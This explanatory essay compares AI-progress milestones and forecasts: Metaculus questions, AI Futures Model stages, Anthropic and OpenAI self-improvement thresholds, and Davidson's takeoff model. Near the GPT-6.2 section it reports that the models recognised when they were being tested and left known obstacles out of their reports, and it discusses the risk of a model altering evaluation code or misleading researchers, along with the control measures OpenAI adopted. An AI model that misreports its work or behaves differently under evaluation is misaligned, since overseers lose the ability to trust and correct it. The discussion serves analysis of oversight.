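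Another limit of the study is that developers chose whether to adopt AI, so those who did may have differed from the others in ways that matching can't remove. Placebo tests with ordinary coding tools showed no similar effect, which makes this less worrying. The study also had little direct information about software quality, and its data leave out most programs that companies write for their own use. The data could therefore omit an agent that saves a bank's staff thousands of hours but produces no public release.

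More releases don't necessarily mean people get more use out of software, either. Demirer and colleagues also tracked new applications in four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has generally risen since mid-2025, although it barely changed in one marketplace. But total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't increased in any of the four, and a growing share of apps fail to find even a modest audience. The additional apps may be worse, or people may need more time to discover the good ones. If the problem is discovery, some of the missing output could still appear later, but the marketplace data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

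## Which milestones could be checked instead?

Economic growth is easy to observe but may lag behind advances in AI. Forecasters and AI companies have also defined milestones for AI itself. Metaculus uses lists of tests, two research groups describe the workers AI would have to match, and Anthropic and OpenAI have set thresholds for how much AI speeds up their own research. These are all more precise than "the singularity", but each leaves some room for judgement, so it matters who decides whether a milestone has been reached.

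### Four tests and a model car

Metaculus opened its question on "weakly general" AI in January 2020. An early wording, in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, required a single system to do four things that a typical college-educated person finds easy:

- reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person in conversation, of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize
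- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense about what pronouns refer to
- reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

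The system also had to be unified enough to, for example, explain its answer to an exam question or report its progress in the game. A developer couldn't qualify by bundling four specialised programs.

The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system or its developers credibly state that it meets the criteria. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses take a majority vote. The official date is the day the public could first read or hear about the system and its abilities, so the panel might decide in 2029 that weakly general AI arrived in 2027. A forecaster waiting for the question to resolve would then find out two years late.

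Metaculus has a question with stricter criteria for "general" AI. To qualify, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it, score highly on tests of knowledge and programming, and control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car from the instructions. The robotics requirement helps explain why forecasters expect general AI years after the weak kind. But an AI could take over all of AI research without meeting that requirement.

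At the end of August 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) was 19 April 2027. It moved to 17 October 2027 two months later and to 23 August 2028 by late July 2026. The expected wait therefore grew from 20 months to 25 during a year in which AI improved a great deal. The forecast for general AI moved earlier, from June 2033 in October 2025 to October 2032 in July 2026.

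The criteria themselves are a likely reason for the growing wait. Nobody holds the Loebner competition any more, leading models have probably been trained on far more than ten SAT exams, and AI companies have little to gain from showing that their latest model can learn an old Atari game. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A system that can do this would still not count as weakly general until someone had shown that it met the SAT and Atari criteria.

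Metaculus questions also give odd results when combined into a timeline. In October 2025, the median forecast for the time between weakly general AI and superintelligence was 32.8 months. Adding this to the date for weakly general AI puts superintelligence in July 2030, about three years before the site's date for general AI. Medians don't add up exactly, and only 332 people had answered the question about the time between the two, compared with about 1,800 for general AI. Even so, the discrepancy is too large to treat the three questions as steps in a single forecast.

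### Whom could AI replace?

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, defines its earlier milestones by comparing AI with the staff of a company trying to build AGI, and its later ones by comparing AI with experts in general. The AI Futures Model has five main milestones.

| Milestone | What AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Do all of the company's coding, replacing its entire coding staff |
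| Superhuman AI researcher | Do all of the company's AI R&D |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Beat the company's best researcher by twice the margin by which that person beats the median researcher |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Beat the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the margin by which they beat the median professional |

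This sequence suits a forecaster interested in self-improvement because its early steps concern the work that would drive that improvement. But only the company could test the first two steps properly, for example by checking whether its research slowed down when its human coders were away. No independent panel decides whether AI has reached a milestone, and people could disagree for years about whether AI that still needed occasional help counted as an automated coder.

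The definitions based on margins also need a scale. Suppose the median researcher makes one useful discovery a year and the best makes four. The best researcher is ahead by three discoveries, so an AI ahead of the best researcher by twice that margin would make ten. But we could describe the best researcher as four times as productive as the median. On this logarithmic scale, an AI with twice the margin would be 16 times as productive as the best researcher and make 64 discoveries a year.

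The AI Futures Model treats coding and "research taste", the ability to choose experiments well, as separate skills. In the model, AI automates coding first and later develops superhuman research taste, which speeds up progress further. Kwa's simpler model for METR doesn't separate the two skills. He regards its date for 99% automation as a forecast of either an automated coder or a superhuman AI researcher, so it gives a single date for two milestones that could be years apart in the AI Futures Model.

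Kwa says the AI Futures Model's fast timeline reaches superintelligence by about mid-2031. He also thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless people deliberately slow AI down or progress stalls. By a stall he means something like computing power and human labour growing more slowly from about 2030, no breakthroughs in model design, and companies finding nothing new to spend their resources on that improves performance. This is a strong claim from someone who put little weight on his own model's exact dates, but it is useful because people could check its conditions by 2030.

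The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well experts and skilled amateurs predict the future, compares AI with a much wider range of workers. Its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, requires AGI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI that outperformed nearly all programmers, lawyers and accountants but not the 90th-percentile diplomat would not count as AGI. The institute asked its panellists when most of them would agree that AGI exists, so their forecasts are about the panel's future opinion.

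The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. A forecaster who held both of the experts' median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (half of 80%). Her 50% date would be later than 2050, at least 17 years after Metaculus's date for general AI. Differences between the experts and Metaculus's forecasters probably explain some of this gap, but the word "every" also contributes to it.

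A vote doesn't depend on an old exam or a discontinued prize, because the panellists can consider everything AI does at the time they vote. But they can also change what they mean by matching a professional as AI improves, which would make a forecast from 2026 hard to score in 2040.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic, five times as fast at OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI set thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's threshold is a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress due to AI itself. In a September 2026 system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, Anthropic judged that it had not reached this threshold.

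METR's later findings put Anthropic close to the threshold of a twofold speed-up from AI. METR estimated that the company's overall pace had doubled and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Subtracting the other causes gives a speed-up from AI of 1.8 times. Dividing the new pace by the pace without AI gives 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7 times. Both figures are below two. If AI's share stayed at 80%, the overall speed-up needed to reach the threshold would be 2.25 times by the first method and about 2.7 times by the second. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of three, which would be enough by either method. A forecaster who uses this milestone has to specify the method of attribution and how many months count as "sustained".

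The baseline matters just as much. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic described a dramatic acceleration as two years' worth of growth in effective compute within one year, based on the average pace from 2018 to 2024. It estimated that pace at 35-fold a year, so the threshold was roughly 1,000-fold growth in a year, and the doubling time would have to fall from about ten weeks to five. If effective compute had really been growing only 12-fold a year, as some of the estimates in the previous sections imply, 1,000-fold growth in a year would be nearly three times the earlier pace, rather than twice.

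OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, which sorts dangerous capabilities into levels called High and Critical. Under the April 2025 version, a model reaches High for AI self-improvement if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can work as a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it produces each generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3, which would take about four weeks at that pace.

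OpenAI labelled the superhuman scientist a leading indicator and the fivefold speed-up a lagging one. The second label is apt because by the time anyone has observed progress at five times its old speed for several months, several new generations of AI will already exist.

The main change since August 2026 is OpenAI's first public release of a model that met the High threshold for self-improvement. On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, along with its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Astra met the threshold and Sol did not, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The announcement doesn't establish when OpenAI first had such a model, since an unreleased one could have met the threshold earlier.

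Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists the tests behind the rating. The models had to find out why real OpenAI experiments had failed, write faster programs for an OpenAI chip, shorten the training of a small language model, improve an existing model within a fixed budget, and compete with reference solutions to machine-learning problems. Zvi doubted that the tests gave a complete picture, but thought they were good enough when combined with what OpenAI had learned from using the models internally. Outsiders can't see what OpenAI learned that way, and none of the tests directly measures how much more OpenAI's researchers get done with the models.

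An outsider who tracked only general measures of ability wouldn't have noticed that one of the two models had crossed a threshold. The models' scores were very close on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, although Astra did much better on several other tests.

The AI could also distort the evidence. Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when OpenAI was testing it, and both models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. One risk OpenAI analyses is that a model could alter evaluation code or results, or mislead researchers about their experiments. If AI does most of the research, it may also produce most of the data that a company uses to judge how much AI is speeding up research.

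OpenAI acted on the rating. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that before expanding Astra's internal use, the company better isolated its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that can stop the models' tasks. Such consequences make the milestone more meaningful than one that appears only in a forecast, but they also give a company a reason to avoid crossing it. Zvi gave OpenAI credit for admitting that Astra had reached High. If a future threshold required a company to stop a profitable project, a forecaster would have more reason to want an outside judge.

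Neither company's speed threshold requires progress to keep accelerating, so a single jump to a faster but constant pace could meet either one without a singularity in the sense of ever-shorter doublings. Progress can also accelerate through many doublings without meeting either threshold. With Forethought's median ratio of 97% and no initial jump, the pace takes about 23 doublings to become twice as fast and 53 to become five times as fast.

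OpenAI has since suggested a measure that might be easier to compare over time. It published figures on how the perplexity of its models had improved during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If every company tested its models on the same text, a long public series of these figures would help outsiders detect a change in the pace of progress. But it would leave out improvements from reinforcement learning and better tools, which have become a large part of AI progress.

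### Warning or confirmation

The table compares the milestones for someone who wants to know whether AI is about to speed up its own development. A milestone gives warning if AI could reach it before most of the acceleration happens.

| Milestone | Can outsiders measure it? | Warning or confirmation? | Tied to a capability? | Tied to an impact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: weakly general AI | Yes, if someone runs the tests | Weak warning | Yes, four narrow ones | No |
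| Metaculus: general AI | Yes, with a public demonstration | Could come before or after | Yes, including robotics | No |
| AI Futures: automated coder | Only with the company's help | Warning | Yes | Only on the company's coding |
| AI Futures: superintelligence | Roughly, if they have access to the AI | Confirmation | Yes | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute: AGI | Partly, by comparing AI with professionals | Probably confirmation | Yes, across many occupations | No |
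| Anthropic: twofold acceleration | Partly, as METR did with inside access | Confirmation, but possibly of an early stage | No | Only on AI research |
| OpenAI: High | Partly, since some tests are internal | Warning | Yes | Only on researchers' productivity |
| OpenAI: Critical | Only with the company's help | Warning from the superhuman scientist, confirmation from the fivefold speed-up | Yes for the scientist, no for the speed-up | Only on AI research |
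| Shorter doublings after full automation | Only through rough estimates | Confirmation | Only through full automation | No |

The milestones that give the best warning depend on information from inside a few companies. Metaculus's tests are public, but passing an exam and finishing a game provide little evidence about AI research. METR's work at Anthropic offers a partial solution, because outsiders with access can check a company's judgement even if readers can't see all of the evidence.

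None of the milestones measures an effect on the wider world, and they leave out some capabilities that matter a great deal for safety. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson writes that his model can predict when AI could automate 30% of R&D or produce more cognitive output than ten billion people, but not when AI will understand its own situation or become superhuman at persuasion and deception. These abilities might arrive at about the same time as the ones in the table, but a company could announce that it was below every research threshold while its AI was already very good at deceiving people.

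### How far apart can the dates be?

Davidson's simulations illustrate how far apart the dates of these milestones can be on a single trajectory. In *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides about his model, he responds to the objection that measuring from 20% automation is arbitrary. He reports growth rates at various times before AI could automate all cognitive tasks, instead of the time between two levels of automation. The table gives median doubling times in years.

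| Quantity | 10 years before | 5 years before | 2 years before | 1 year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Software | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| World output | 21.1 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

In the model, the doubling time of software falls from almost three years to about ten weeks before full automation. The largest proportional drop, a factor of six, comes between two years and one year before full automation. World output grows by about 3% a year at the start and about 170% a year at the end, so before AI can do everything, the economy is already doubling in less than a year.

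Software progress becomes more than 14 times as fast, but none of this counts towards a singularity under the doubling-time definition.

To turn the medians into dates, we assume that full automation arrives at the start of 2040 and that doubling times fall by a constant percentage each year between the points in Davidson's table. The two speed-ups apply Anthropic's and OpenAI's multiples to software alone, with the 2030 pace as the baseline. The last column shows the results if output responds to AI three years late and nothing else changes.

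| Milestone | Date in the simulation | Date if output lags by three years |
|---|---|---|
| World output grows 5% a year | Early 2032 | Early 2035 |
| World output grows 20% a year | Late 2036 | Late 2039 |
| Software improves twice as fast as in 2030 | Early 2037 | Early 2037 |
| World output grows 30% a year | Late 2037 | Late 2040 |
| Software improves five times as fast as in 2030 | Mid-2038 | Mid-2038 |
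| World output doubles in a year | Late 2038 | Late 2041 |
| Full automation | Start of 2040 | Start of 2040 |
| Doublings keep getting shorter after full automation | After 2040, if at all | After 2040, if at all |

Without a lag, the dates range from 2032 to after 2040. Growth reaches 20% more than three years before any singularity whose definition requires doublings to get shorter after full automation.

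The date of the singularity also depends on which tasks must be automated. In his table, Davidson counts back from the automation of all cognitive tasks, but he thinks AI R&D may be considerably easier to automate than the rest of the economy. Suppose AI took over all of AI R&D at the start of 2038, two years before it took over everything else. The fall in software's doubling time from 1.2 years to 0.2 would come after full automation of AI R&D, and a forecaster who counted only those tasks would date the start of the singularity to 2038.

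These dates only illustrate the problem. Davidson took the median of each quantity separately, so the software and output figures in a column may come from different simulated futures. The table is also a poor guide to how close we are to full automation today. Some recent estimates have software doubling every four or five months, which the model reaches only between one and two years before full automation, but the world economy is growing at about 3% a year, which puts us ten years or more before it. The two conflict largely because Davidson assumed slow software progress initially, so the relative change in each row is more informative than its level.

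Davidson's model has no delay between developing AI and using it, so companies start to benefit as soon as AI can do a task and there are enough chips to run it. He notes that this "strongly" suggests the model's growth rates for world output are also too high.

Adding a delay changes the order of events. With the three-year delay in the table, output doesn't grow by 30% a year or double in a year until after full automation, and 20% growth comes only a few weeks or months before it. The software milestones stay where they were because Davidson expects shorter delays in AI research and chip production. Customers don't deal directly with either, so there are fewer regulations and less backlash from people who distrust AI.

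In practice the software dates would move a little too. If organisations were slow to use early AI systems, those systems would earn less money and do less research. This would reduce investment in the next systems, and Davidson expects AGI would arrive later as a result. The adoption delay might also shrink as AI improved, since better AI could do more of the work of installing itself. Growth would then start later but accelerate more suddenly. If the delay fell from three years for the AI behind 20% growth to a year and a half for the AI behind the one-year doubling, the economy would go from one to the other in a few months instead of nearly two years.

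Deployment lags also strengthen Davidson's worry that economic signs may come too late. Without these lags, his model has AI adding $10 trillion a year to world output some time before AI could kill everyone if it wanted to. He expects the real gap to be many years shorter, and thinks AI could plausibly become that dangerous first.
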